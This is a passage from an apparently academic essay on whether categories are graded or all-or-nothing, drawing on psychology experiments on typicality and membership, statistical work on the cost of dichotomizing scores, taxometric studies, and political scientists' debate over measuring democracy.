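In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) made the most influential objection to reading typicality ratings as degrees of membership. They found that people judge some even numbers to be better examples than others, rating 2 as a good example and 34 as a poor one. But every whole number divisible by two is even, so 34 is no less even than 2. Differences in typicality therefore need not reflect differences in membership.

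The finding shows that we can't use typicality ratings to determine whether a category has an exact definition, since people rate some members as more typical than others either way. It doesn't show that all categories have exact definitions. A bookshelf might be rated less typical than a chair because it is furniture to a lesser degree, or because it is fully furniture but a less typical example. Similarly, someone who calls a chatbot a poor example of a thinker might mean that it thinks to a lesser degree, or that it is fully a thinker but an atypical one.

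This objection does not apply to McCloskey and Glucksberg's results, because their students gave yes-or-no answers about membership. Someone who knows arithmetic may rate 34 a poor example of an even number, but is unlikely to call it even one week and odd a few weeks later.

Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, tried to separate typicality from membership by asking about both. He explained the difference to 19 students at the University of Michigan, who rated each item first for typicality and then for membership. They could choose "not at all", "completely" or one of seven steps in between. One of the categories was "female", which Kalish assumed to be all-or-nothing, with items such as "waitress" and "policewoman". About 80% of the membership ratings for this category were at either end of the scale, but only 46% of the typicality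 ratings were. So the students could tell the two questions apart, at least partly.

Participants in Kalish's experiment gave intermediate answers about membership more often for animals than for "female", and more often still for artefacts such as vehicles and clothing. Even the penguin, the standard example of an untypical but full member, got an intermediate answer 40% of the time when participants were asked how far it is a bird, compared with less than 10% for the hummingbird. The penguin result seems to contradict other studies in which practically everyone says "yes" when asked whether a penguin is a bird. Perhaps people gave intermediate answers because they were offered a scale. Kalish allows that typicality may still have influenced the answers about membership, so the experiment gives only modest support to graded membership.

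### Pet fish and striped apples

Another objection to prototypes concerns how they combine. People constantly meet new combinations of familiar concepts. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", presumably for catching trout. If concepts are prototypes, there should be some way to derive the prototype of "trout flashlight" from those of "trout" and "flashlight".

In 1981 Osherson and Smith argued that the usual fuzzy rule for "and" fails to explain how concepts combine. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Similarly, an apple with stripes is an odd apple but could be a perfect striped apple. The rule takes the smaller of the two scores, so it can never rate something higher as a striped apple than as an apple. If the apple scores 0.3 as an apple and 0.9 as a striped thing, it scores only 0.3 as a striped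 apple.

Kamp and Partee replied in 1995 by separating typicality from degree of membership. An apple with stripes is fully an apple and fully striped, so its degree of membership in "striped apple" is 1, and membership poses no puzzle. The combination increases its typicality, which needs a separate explanation. For borderline cases, they proposed that degree of membership is the proportion of acceptable ways of making a word precise under which the word applies. In Hampton's example, the threshold for "tall" could lie anywhere between 170 and 180 centimetres, so a man of 172 is tall to degree 0.2 and a man of 178 to degree 0.8. Because this is a version of supervaluationism, "tall and not tall" is still false.

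Hampton objects that the proposal works for "tall" only because height puts people in order. Any acceptable threshold that counts the shorter of two men as tall also counts the taller one. No such measure orders tomatoes, avocados, pumpkins and olives as fruit. Without some order, each counts as a fruit in half of the possible ways of sorting the borderline cases, so each gets 0.5. Yet people call tomatoes and avocados fruit more often than they do pumpkins and olives. Hampton thinks the only plausible source for this order is similarity to other fruit, which Kamp and Partee wanted to leave to typicality.

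People also don't seem to combine categories as logic requires. In one of Hampton's experiments, 60% of the participants said that mushrooms are vegetables and nobody said that they are fruit. By ordinary logic, 60% should have accepted that mushrooms are "fruits or vegetables", but 100% did. He suggests that people merge the two prototypes into something broader, like what a greengrocer sells. For "pet fish", they would have to resolve conflicts between features, because typical pets are warm and furry and live at home, while typical fish are cold and slimy and live in the sea. A pet fish is cold and slimy but lives at home.

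This describes the result well but doesn't explain how someone who knew only the two prototypes could work out which feature to keep when the two conflict. People may simply know what goldfish are like. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued from such difficulties that concepts can't be prototypes, since the meaning of a phrase has to come from the meanings of its parts. A more cautious conclusion is that prototypes explain how people recognise examples better than they explain how phrases get their meaning.

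### One score, two measures

Osherson and Smith also thought that typicality and membership must depend on different things, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin but both are fully birds. Hampton replies that two measures can depend on the same quantity without always changing together. For example, a teacher may use the same exam marks to award grades and to decide who passes. Two students with very different marks can both pass, even though passing depends only on marks.

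In his threshold model, similarity to the prototype determines both measures. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Degree of membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a lower limit L, rises in an S-shaped curve up to a higher limit H, and then stays at 1. One of the formulas he gives for a similarity of S is:

- M = 0 if S is below L
- M = 2 × [(S − L) / (H − L)]² in the lower half of the borderline region
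- M = 1 − 2 × [(H − S) / (H − L)]² in the upper half
- M = 1 if S is above H

Suppose that L is 4, H is 8, and similarity to the bird prototype is 9 for penguins and 12 for robins. The other rows are for imaginary creatures that are less like birds.

| | Similarity, and so typicality | Degree of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Creature A | 3 | 0 |
| Creature B | 5 | 0.125 |
| Creature C | 6 | 0.5 |
| Creature D | 7 | 0.875 |
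| Penguin | 9 | 1 |
| Robin | 12 | 1 |

For creature B, for example, M = 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125.

The curve has this shape because the threshold for saying "yes" varies between people and between occasions. Creature B meets few of these thresholds, creature C meets about half, and the penguin meets all of them. Lassiter and Goodman's model of "tall" uses a similar idea, with height in place of similarity.

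Hampton tested the model on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, using 482 items in 17 categories. When he plotted the proportion of "yes" answers, his measure of membership, against average typicality, the points lay close to an S-shaped curve. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* also reports systematic exceptions. Some arose because people gave unfamiliar things low typicality ratings, or because typicality reflected associations that have little to do with membership. The single score therefore approximates membership well but does not fully explain it.

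The model also needs an adjustment for words such as "bully" and "tall", where a better example is one further along a scale, not one closer to the average. With that adjustment, it is an answer to Osherson and Smith's argument about robins and penguins. Armstrong and colleagues' case is different because similarity has no part in making a number even, although 2 may resemble other familiar even numbers more than 34 does. The threshold model applies to categories that people recognise by resemblance, and whether a given category is one of these is a separate question.

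### Sharp lines in different places

In practice, Hampton's degree of membership is the probability that a person will say an item belongs to a category. He warns against treating it as a degree of truth. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, everyone may be unsure and lean slightly towards "yes", or 60% may firmly believe it is a sport while 40% firmly believe it isn't. In the second case, no individual regards chess as a borderline sport, and the fuzziness comes only from disagreement between people.

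The same thing can happen with a series of cases. Suppose five voters judge the line of 101 politicians, and they require a socialist to support at least 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 of the hundred measures, respectively.

| Politician | Voters who say "socialist" |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 35 | 20% |
| 45 | 40% |
| 55 | 60% |
| 65 | 80% |
| 75 | 100% |

With thousands of voters, the steps would become a smooth curve. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that "socialist" is a matter of degree, even though every voter draws a sharp line. Averaging would also hide any disagreement about which policies matter.

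Asking the same people twice helps show whether their answers differ because they hold firm but opposing opinions or because each person answers at random. Suppose 60% call chess a sport. The chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If everyone has a firm opinion, nobody changes their answer in the second session. If each person instead answers at random, with a 60% chance of "yes" each time, each has a 48% chance of changing their answer, the same as the chance that two people disagree.

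McCloskey and Glucksberg's results fall between these extremes. According to Hampton, students changed their answers more often for borderline items, but they contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another. So people differ from one another in lasting ways, and individuals are also undecided about some items. Averaging makes each person's concept look more graded than it is, but individual concepts are not perfectly sharp either.

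Other studies have found lasting differences. Steven Verheyen and colleagues, whose work Égré describes, found that whom people call tall depends partly on their own height and on what height they consider ideal. The psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues showed 60 photographs of containers, such as cups, jars and juice boxes, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, with correlations above 0.90. But they grouped the containers very differently when naming them, with correlations of only 0.35 to 0.55. Although the study compared speakers of different languages, it shows that people can perceive the same similarities and still put the boundaries in different places, which is a difficulty for any theory that derives boundaries from similarity alone.

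Hampton found that people were no more consistent in judging category membership when they could set difficult cases aside. Two groups judged items such as whether an olive is a fruit or sociology a science. One group had to answer "true" or "false". The other could also answer "unsure", and was told to do so unless completely certain. When both groups returned two weeks later, people in the second group changed their definite answers just as often as people in the first group switched between "true" and "false". This suggests that individuals don't have a clearly marked zone of borderline cases, even if they usually know that some cases are difficult.

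Hampton attributes that knowledge to people's beliefs about how others use the word. A person can always compare an item with her own threshold at that moment, but she may hesitate to call a tomato a fruit because she estimates how many other speakers would agree and realises that there is no consensus. In another of his studies, people who had called an item an intermediate case chose a reason for doing so. Their choices were evenly divided between not knowing enough, the words having more than one meaning, and uncertainty about whether to take the category in a broad or a narrow sense. People's own explanations of borderline cases therefore include several that don't involve partial membership.

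These results affect how we should read polls. If 60% of voters call Ben a socialist, the poll measures agreement about a label. It doesn't show that Ben is 60% socialist or that any voter thinks so. To learn to what degree voters consider him a socialist, a pollster would have to ask them directly, preferably twice, a few weeks apart.

### Hidden essences

Some psychologists think that resemblance is only a clue to membership, especially for animals, plants and substances. In 1989 Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe things such as tigers or pieces of gold have an underlying nature that makes them what they are, even though most people can't say what it is. Their concept contains a placeholder for this essence, to be filled in by experts. A tiger without stripes would be untypical but still fully a tiger, because it would still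 have the essence. If people think this way, they should treat membership in these categories as all-or-nothing and regard their own uncertainty as ignorance. This resembles the epistemicists' view of vagueness, but it is a claim about what people believe.

In a second experiment, Kalish tested this without asking for ratings. He told 20 students about John and Jane, who come across a strange animal. John says it is a lizard, and Jane says it isn't. The students had to decide whether one of the two must be wrong, because a discoverable fact would settle the matter, or whether people can legitimately disagree. He used similar stories about artefacts, about exactly defined categories such as "even number" and "square", and about words such as "tall" and "friendly".

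The students rarely allowed disagreement about the defined categories but mostly allowed it about words like "friendly". An essentialist would expect them to treat disagreement about animals like disagreement about even numbers. For dogs, 80% of the students said that one person must be wrong, but for lizards only 58% did. Overall, they accepted disagreement about animals significantly more often than about the defined categories. Hampton describes a later study in which Kalish found that people were more likely to see disputes about animals as matters of fact than disputes about artefacts. But a substantial minority still considered the classification of animals a matter of opinion.

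Preliminary work for the experiment with John and Jane suggests one reason. Many of the students who accepted disagreement about animals thought that the two people might be using different criteria, such as an animal's appearance and its biology. Each criterion could give a definite answer even if it was unsettled which one to use, so the students who accepted disagreement were not necessarily saying that an animal can be partly a lizard.

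Experiments on deference to experts have given similarly mixed results. Nick Braisby told people that a food such as salmon had been genetically modified, and that biologists either did or did not still consider it salmon. About 75% of answers followed the biologists, compared with the 50% expected if their opinion made no difference. The figure fell to 63% when the added genes came from an unrelated kind of animal or plant. When the opinion came from other shoppers instead, about 60% of answers still followed it, so part of the effect may be a general willingness to go along with others.

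The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of essentialism. People treat biological categories as more factual than artefact categories, though many don't treat biological categories as strictly all-or-nothing. These beliefs don't show whether essences exist. Hampton points out that biologists have no precise definition of "species", and that neighbouring species of trees can produce hybrids that are fertile to varying degrees. Some philosophers think that natural kinds are clusters of properties without a single essence.

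Essentialism can still help explain why some disputes about labels feel different from others. Few voters expect scientists to discover whether Ana is a socialist. But if one of the two colleagues believes thinking has a hidden nature, as gold does, he will expect a closer look at the chatbot to prove one of them wrong. If the other uses "thinking" more like "furniture", she may agree with him about everything they find inside the chatbot and still see room for disagreement about whether it thinks.

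## What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Someone who hears that Ana is a socialist will expect her to vote for some bills and against others. A label's predictive content is how much it improves expectations like these. Voters may never agree on where "socialist" begins, but they can check how well the label predicts other facts about politicians, and whether a score would predict them better. The argument that a score does better has four premises:

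- There is an underlying quantity, such as how much of the economy a politician wants the state to own.
- Other facts vary with this quantity even among cases on the same side of the threshold.
- People can measure the quantity well enough.
- People who have the score can use it.

The conclusion is that the label predicts those other facts worse than the score does.

Part of this conclusion follows from logic alone. Anyone who knows the score and the threshold can work out the label, but nobody can work out the score from the label, so an ideal reasoner never predicts worse with the score than with the label. The premises are needed to show that real people with real scores would predict better. The second premise matters most, because if all politicians above the threshold behaved alike, and so did all those below it, the score would not improve predictions.

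### What splitting at the average costs

Imagine a large parliament in which every politician has a score from 0 to 100 for supporting public ownership. Researchers want to predict how often each politician will vote to spend more in the next hundred votes on public spending. Suppose that the scores and the numbers of votes both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of 50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20. The correlation between them is 0.6. The best prediction from the score is then:

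predicted votes = 50 + 0.6 × (score − 50)

A newspaper now calls everyone above 50 a socialist. In a normal distribution, the upper half averages 0.798 standard deviations above the mean, or 16 points here, so the average socialist scores 66 and the average non-socialist 34. The formula gives 59.6 votes for a score of 66 and 40.4 for a score of 34. These are the best predictions a reader can make from the labels alone.

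| Score | Label | Votes predicted from the score | Votes predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not a socialist | 26.0 | 40.4 |
| 49 | not a socialist | 49.4 | 40.4 |
| 51 | socialist | 50.6 | 59.6 |
| 90 | socialist | 74.0 | 59.6 |

The label gives the same prediction for someone just over the cutoff and someone far above it, although their scores suggest a difference of 23 votes. It also predicts a difference of 19 votes between the politicians at 49 and 51, whose scores suggest a difference of about one.

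To find the overall loss, let x be a politician's score and y the number of votes, both in standard deviations from the average. Then y is 0.6x plus something unrelated to x. Let the label be +1 for socialists and −1 for everyone else. Because the label has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with y is the average of label × y, which equals 0.6 times the average of label × x. Multiplying x by the label removes any minus sign, and the average size of x in a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.798. The correlation therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.798 = 0.48.

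Squaring a correlation gives the explained variance, the share of the variation in y that the prediction accounts for. In this case, splitting at the average reduces it from 36% to 23%. Such a split keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the explained variance whatever the original correlation.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen made this calculation well known, and his paper *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) also gives the loss for other cuts. A cut multiplies the correlation by h/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of people on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. The last column applies his results to the imaginary parliament.

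| Distance of the cut from the average | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept | 36% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.76 | 58% | 21% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.66 | 44% | 16% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 0.52 | 27% | 10% |

Labels that apply to few people therefore lose the most information. Cohen noted that psychiatric researchers often set the cutoff near the extreme to count only "clear-cut" cases, which makes the loss worse.

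Replacing the outcome with a label as well weakens the correlation further. Cohen assumed that a second split at the average would multiply the correlation by 0.798 again. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) corrected this in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, showing that a correlation of r becomes 2 × arcsin(r)/π. For the parliament, 0.6 becomes 0.41, and the explained variance falls to 17%. A socialist has a 70% chance of casting more than 50 votes for higher spending, compared with 50% for a politician picked at random.

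Explained variance can make the loss sound larger than it is. The typical error in predicting a politician's votes is 20 with no information, 17.6 with the label and 16 with the score. A reader making a single prediction would hardly notice the difference between 17.6 and 16, but it matters more to researchers trying to detect a weak relationship. Cohen considered a study of 80 people in which the true correlation is 0.30. Researchers who use the scores have a 78% chance of detecting it. Splitting the scores at the average lowers that chance to 57%, as much as dropping 30 of the 80 people would.

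Labels can also create false findings. MacCallum and colleagues built a sample of 100 cases, each with two scores and an outcome. The two scores had a correlation of 0.5, and the second added nothing to predictions from the first. But when they split both scores at the median, the second seemed to have its own effect. The first label omits the differences within each half, and the second label partly captures them because the scores are correlated. A study that used labels for ownership and redistribution could likewise show an effect of redistribution that is due entirely to ownership.

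Researchers sometimes defend splitting a variable into two groups because it raised the correlation in their data. In small samples this often happens by chance. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.10, and splitting raised the correlation in 4,126 of them. With samples of 300 people and a true correlation of 0.50, it did so only twice.

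Despite these warnings, splitting remains common. MacCallum and colleagues found it in 110 of 958 articles that three psychology journals published between 1998 and 2000, and only about a fifth of those gave a reason. *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour* (2024) reports that 30% of the papers it reviewed from six journals turned continuous variables into categories.

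Data on mental disorders suggest that the loss also occurs outside idealised bell curves. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller combined 58 studies in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (2011) and estimated that continuous measures are 37% more valid than yes-or-no ones, meaning roughly that they relate more strongly to other things they should relate to. If validity is a correlation, replacing a continuous measure with a yes-or-no one multiplies it by 1/1.37 = 0.73. Cohen's formula gives the same multiplier for a cut between half and one standard deviation from the average.

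The same problem can arise when the number is a credence. Suppose software gives each of a hundred voters a 30% probability of being Black. About thirty probably are, but a researcher who assigns everyone the most probable label will count no Black voters. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (2025) found that common ways of turning probabilities into labels can undercount minority groups and distort estimates of where they live.

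### Degree classes

The biologist Richard Dawkins made the case against labels in the New Statesman. British examiners may argue over whether an answer deserves 52 or 55 marks, but their universities publish only whether each student got a first, a second or a third. The lowest first is usually much closer in marks to the highest second than to the highest first. Dawkins blames "the discontinuous mind", his term for the insistence on sorting a continuous reality into separate categories. He objects to the poverty line for the same reason.

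Dawkins thinks that degree classes throw away most of the information in the marks. This is fair if we care about rank order, since a tutor who writes that a student came third out of 106 tells an employer much more than "she got a first" would. But for predicting something else from the marks, much depends on the number of classes. If marks follow a normal distribution and each class has the same number of students, the classes keep the following shares of the explained variance:

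| Number of classes | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |

These figures are only a rough guide because real degree classes differ in size, but they suggest that much of the loss comes from using only two labels. A newspaper that described politicians as "strongly", "fairly", "slightly" or "not at all" socialist would avoid more than half of that loss. Students near a boundary would still have reason to complain, however many classes there were.

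### Labels that stand in for other questions

Sometimes a person who asks for a label wants to know something else. In *Disguised Queries*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a factory worker who sorts objects into two bins. Blue, egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. The factory sorts them for their metal. About 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do.

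If an object looks exactly like a blegg but a scanner finds palladium in it, the worker should put it in the rube bin. But to guess whether it glows in the dark, he should treat it as a blegg, because nearly all objects that look like bleggs glow, whichever metal they contain. Once he knows the object's appearance, its metal and whether it glows, he gains nothing by asking whether it is really a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that people use this question to ask different things on different occasions. He thinks it is a mistake to settle disputes about what counts as a blegg with a dictionary, because a definition can't change what the objects are like.

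People may also ask "Is Ana a socialist?" to find out different things. A railway manager may want to know whether she would nationalise his company, and a surgeon whether she would raise taxes on high incomes. The manager should look at her score for public ownership, which is 9, and the surgeon at her score for redistribution, which is 5. The argument for scores therefore supports using the score relevant to each question rather than a single total.

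Yudkowsky adds that nobody would have a reason to care about the question if it weren't standing in for some query. This seems too strong, because people often learn a label before they know what they will want to predict. The label "blegg" lets people guess an object's fur, flexibility, metal and glow all at once. A score for blueness alone would be less useful for these guesses. A purple object that is otherwise like a blegg is only halfway to blue, but it still has a 95% chance of containing vanadium.

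### Do people come in types?

"Blegg" works so well because the objects form two clusters, with very few in between. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters like this, in which some underlying mechanism keeps the features together. Where clusters exist, the first premise of the argument for scores is at best misleading, because even if a quantity runs from one cluster to the other, hardly anything has an intermediate value.

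A label loses much less when scores form separate clusters. Suppose that half the politicians in a parliament score around 20 and half around 80, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. The variance between the groups is 30² = 900 and the variance within them is 5² = 25, so the label accounts for 900/925, or 97%, of the variation in scores, compared with 64% for a bell curve. If the remaining differences are all measurement error, the label loses nothing. Dawkins accepts that university degree classes might make sense if the distribution of marks had several peaks with deep valleys between them.

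Psychologists have developed tests for whether people differ by type or by degree, which Paul Meehl and his colleagues called taxometric methods. In one test, researchers rank people on one measure of a trait, cut the ranking at many points, and compare the average score on a second measure of the trait above and below each cut. If there are two types, the gap between the averages is widest near the boundary between them. If the trait follows a bell curve, the gap is narrowest in the middle. With a correlation of 0.6 between the measures, the gap is 0.96 standard deviations for a cut at the average and 1.46 for a cut two standard deviations away.

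Researchers used to judge the resulting graphs by eye. Since 2007, many have compared them with graphs of simulated data, some generated from two types and some from a single dimension. An index from 0 to 1 shows which simulation fits better. Values above 0.55 favour types, values below 0.45 favour a dimension, and values in between are ambiguous.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used this index. About 76% favoured a dimension, 17% favoured types, and 8% were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to form types than ordinary differences between people, and none of the 17 areas clearly favoured types overall. Among older findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured types, but Haslam and colleagues attribute this mostly to weaker methods.

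They still found a few plausible types besides biological sex: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. The evidence for most of them was one finding and one independent replication. Religious fundamentalism also looked like a type, but only one research group had found this. We can't infer from these results whether socialists form a type, or whether democracies do.

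The way researchers recruit people can make a matter of degree look like a distinct type. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of conditions that begin in childhood. The results for ADHD and language impairment favoured dimensions, while most results for autism favoured types. But every study of autism as a whole showed signs of combining people from different sources, for example by adding diagnosed patients to a general sample. Across all conditions, 65% of analyses of mixed samples found types, compared with 15% of the others.

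Toffalini and colleagues simulated a trait that followed a single bell curve. When they combined 1,000 people from the whole population with 1,000 from the top 1%, the index had a median of 0.88, which is strong but false evidence for types. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47, which is ambiguous. A political scientist who surveyed only the members of a socialist party and a free-market party could make the same mistake, because the two clusters she found might reflect whom she surveyed rather than how opinions vary among voters.

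### Effects with real thresholds

The second premise fails if nothing else varies with the quantity on either side of the threshold. In a parliament with 100 seats, a party whose members all obey it needs 51 seats to pass a bill without help. Winning 60 makes no further difference, so we need to know only whether the party has a majority to predict whether it can pass its bills.

When an outcome depends only on whether a score passes a threshold, a label that changes at that threshold can predict the outcome as well as the score can, but no better. The label can still beat a score that people use badly. Suppose the outcome depends entirely on whether a normally distributed score is above average. The label then explains all of the variation in the outcome, while a straight-line prediction from the score explains only 64%. But someone who has the score and knows where the threshold is can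 predict just as well as someone with the label.

Methodologists disagree about whether this justifies splitting. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, allows it when the scores are highly skewed or when their relation to the other variable is not a straight line. Cohen, like MacCallum and colleagues, thinks researchers should keep the scores even then and fit a curve to them. The second view is more convincing for prediction. Suppose politicians at both ends of the scale often rebel against their parties and those in the middle seldom do. Socialists and non-socialists will then rebel equally often, so anyone using only the label would conclude that ownership has nothing to do with rebellion. Researchers also need the scores to find out whether there is a threshold and where. Toffalini and colleagues cite a study of ADHD in which difficulties in daily life increased steadily with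 the severity of symptoms, with no sign of a threshold.

People can also create a threshold by acting on a label. If employers interview only graduates with at least an upper second, which requires 60 marks, then a student with 60 will get more interviews than one with 59, even if they know the same amount. The degree class may then predict interviews better than a straight-line prediction from the marks would. That would be evidence of how employers choose whom to interview, not of a natural division between students.

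### Noisy scores and false precision

A politician's score of 63 looks more exact than the label "socialist", but the evidence may not support that much precision. If another team of researchers would have given the same politician 58, readers shouldn't attach much importance to a difference between 63 and 61. One might conclude that a rough label reflects the evidence better.

A label derived from a score is subject to the same measurement error. Suppose the cutoff is 50, a politician's true score is 52, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. She has about a one in three chance of scoring below 50 and getting the wrong label. Reporting "52, give or take 5" would show readers that she is close to the cutoff, which the label does not.

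Cohen also rejects the argument that some scales are too crude to justify using every score. Dividing people into two groups keeps the original errors and adds a new one by treating everyone in each group as the same. If only half of the variation in measured scores in the parliament is real, the correlation with votes falls from 0.6 to 0.42, and the explained variance from 36% to 18%. Splitting these noisy scores at the average reduces the explained variance further, to about 11%.

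Noise can justify using a label instead of a score in two situations. If people form two types, small differences in score within a type may be only error, and discarding them does no harm. The label may also come from a better source than the score, since colleagues who have worked with a politician for years might classify her more accurately than a short questionnaire could score her. The third premise therefore has to be checked for each score, but noise alone is not a reason to replace a score with a yes-or-no label.

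### What people do with a score

People may turn a score into a label even when nobody asks them to. Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, tested this in six studies with 1,851 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 people in one study read 17 claims about a topic and then rated their overall impression. For instance, they might read that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely.

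Fisher and Keil calculated an "imbalance score" by counting the claims on one side and subtracting the claims on the other, regardless of strength. Suppose three reports show a weak effect in one direction, worth +1 each, and two show a strong effect in the other, worth −4 each. The imbalance score is 3 − 2 = +1, although the strengths add up to −5. Participants' impressions tended to follow the imbalance score. The same tendency appeared in further studies with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and in judgments of menu prices and factories' carbon dioxide output.

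This weakens the fourth premise, because readers who receive a score may not use all the information in it. Fisher and Keil describe people as giving strength inaccurate weight, which doesn't mean they ignore it completely. Counting may still be the safest method when studies measure strength in ways that can't be compared.

Labels can also influence later judgments on a scale. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated a value from noisy evidence. Midway through, they either decided whether the value lay to the left or right, or received a cue that told them. Their final estimates leaned towards the side they had chosen or been told. Someone who reads "socialist" before the score might therefore use the score less well than someone who sees only the score.

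Labels have an advantage in communication, however. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry almost seven, but a listener with only one decision to make may not need the extra bits. For example, people can distinguish far more shades than they have common names for, yet "the blue folder" is usually enough to find the right folder. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues argued in 2018 that the colour vocabularies of many languages are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

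The most efficient words don't have to mark natural divisions. *The origin of color categories* (2024) found shared colour categories in data from humans but not from monkeys, although one monkey seemed to have a private category. This fits the idea that shared categories depend on more than what the eye can distinguish, though it doesn't prove that people developed them to communicate. A label can therefore be worth having even if it predicts less than a score, but its defenders need to show that it saves enough effort to make up for what it leaves out.

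### Drawing lines in order to act

Even someone who predicts with a score may have to choose between two actions. Suppose a treatment does 40 units of good to a patient who has a disease, and its side effects do 10 units of harm to everyone who takes it. A doctor who wants the best expected result should treat when 40 × p is more than 10, where p is the probability that the patient has the disease, which means when p is above 25%. The threshold comes from the treatment's benefits and harms, not from any change in a patient's body at 25%. If the side effects were worse, the threshold would be higher.

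This is a reason to keep the probability until it is time to act. If a laboratory reports only "diseased" for probabilities above 50% and "healthy" for the rest, the doctor can't tell which of the "healthy" patients are above 25%, and a surgeon who wants to operate only above 80% can't tell which of the "diseased" patients qualify. Both could decide using the probability itself. Toffalini and colleagues likewise think that a diagnosis can be a practical threshold for treatment or support even if the condition is continuous, as long as nobody mistakes it for a natural boundary.

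Sometimes a cutoff has to be public and the same for everyone. Dawkins grants that some 15-year-olds would make better voters than some 40-year-olds, but he accepts a minimum voting age because people dislike the idea of having to pass a test to vote. Age is also easy to check and leaves officials no room to favour their own side. A test of political knowledge might track fitness to vote more closely, but whoever wrote it could use it to exclude opponents, so the most accurate cutoff is not always the best one to use.

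Public lines have drawbacks too. Suppose the poverty line is £200 a week. A government could reduce the number of people counted as poor by raising ten incomes from £198 to £201, while giving nothing to people who live on £90. Reporting how far people fall below the line, as well as how many do, would make this harder to hide. Dawkins goes further and calls the percentage of people below the line a silly thing to ask about. But that percentage is easy to report, and if the line stays fixed, a large rise in it means that many more people have very little money.

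Some decisions don't need a cutoff. A state can withdraw a benefit gradually as income rises, so that an extra pound never costs someone the whole payment. Dawkins objects to the winner-take-all rule in American presidential elections on similar grounds. In 2000 the vote in Florida was almost tied, but one candidate received all 25 of the state's electoral votes. Dividing them in proportion to the popular vote would have given the candidates 13 and 12. Someone who defends a cutoff on practical grounds should therefore explain why the action can't come in degrees.

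### No sharp line does not mean no difference

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of inferring that two things are not really different because there is no sharp boundary between them. For example, politician 100 supports a hundred measures that politician 0 rejects, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are not really different just because no single measure separates socialists from everyone else. The sorites paradox relies on a similar inference from many small differences to no difference at all.

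Dawkins traces human ancestry back to a fish through an unbroken series of parents and children, each child the same species as its parents. He concludes that there was never a first *Homo sapiens*, but he still says that the differences between humans and other species are real and important.

A label with an arbitrary threshold can still be informative, although a weaker version of the fallacy denies this. In the imaginary parliament, the newspaper could have drawn its line at 48 or 53 instead of 50, yet its label still explained 23% of the variation in votes. The score explained 36%, so it is the better choice when both are available, but a reader who has only the label still knows more than one who has neither.

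## Democracy and socialism as graded or binary categories

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a country can be partly a democracy. They have applied rival measures to real questions, such as which governments start wars, so their dispute is a better test of graded and binary categories than an imaginary parliament. Most define democracy by its procedures, such as contested elections, wide suffrage and civil liberties, but they disagree about how to classify countries that have some of these and lack others.

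### Sartori's bounded wholes

The Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori used the word "degreeism" for what he saw as the mistake of treating the difference between democracies and other regimes as a matter of degree. Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, trace his argument to a distinction between two kinds of opposites. Some, such as rich and poor, have intermediate cases, but he thought others, such as married and single or alive and dead, do not. Sartori put democracy and non-democracy in the second group because he regarded political systems as "bounded wholes", whose essential mechanisms are either present or absent. He accepted that some democracies are more democratic than others, but thought researchers should separate democracies from other regimes before comparing them by degree.

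Sartori's examples do little to show that democracy is binary. He contrasted the United States with the Soviet Union, but two clear cases can't show that nothing lies between them. He also conceded that a political system's mechanisms could be present or absent "imperfectly", which seems to allow for degrees. Even his comparisons with life and death and with marriage have become less helpful, as Collier and Adcock point out, since doctors now recognize brain death and couples have more options than marriage or single life.

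Collier and Adcock give a better version of the argument. Suppose a definition of democracy lists four features, and a country scores 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks. Adding the scores gives a scale from 0 to 4. Multiplying them gives a binary result, 1 if the country has all four features and 0 otherwise. Multiplication makes sense if losing any one feature makes the others meaningless. For example, some Latin American countries held fairly free elections after military rule, but the armed forces kept control of important areas of policy. If the winners can't govern, it is doubtful that competitive elections count towards democracy.

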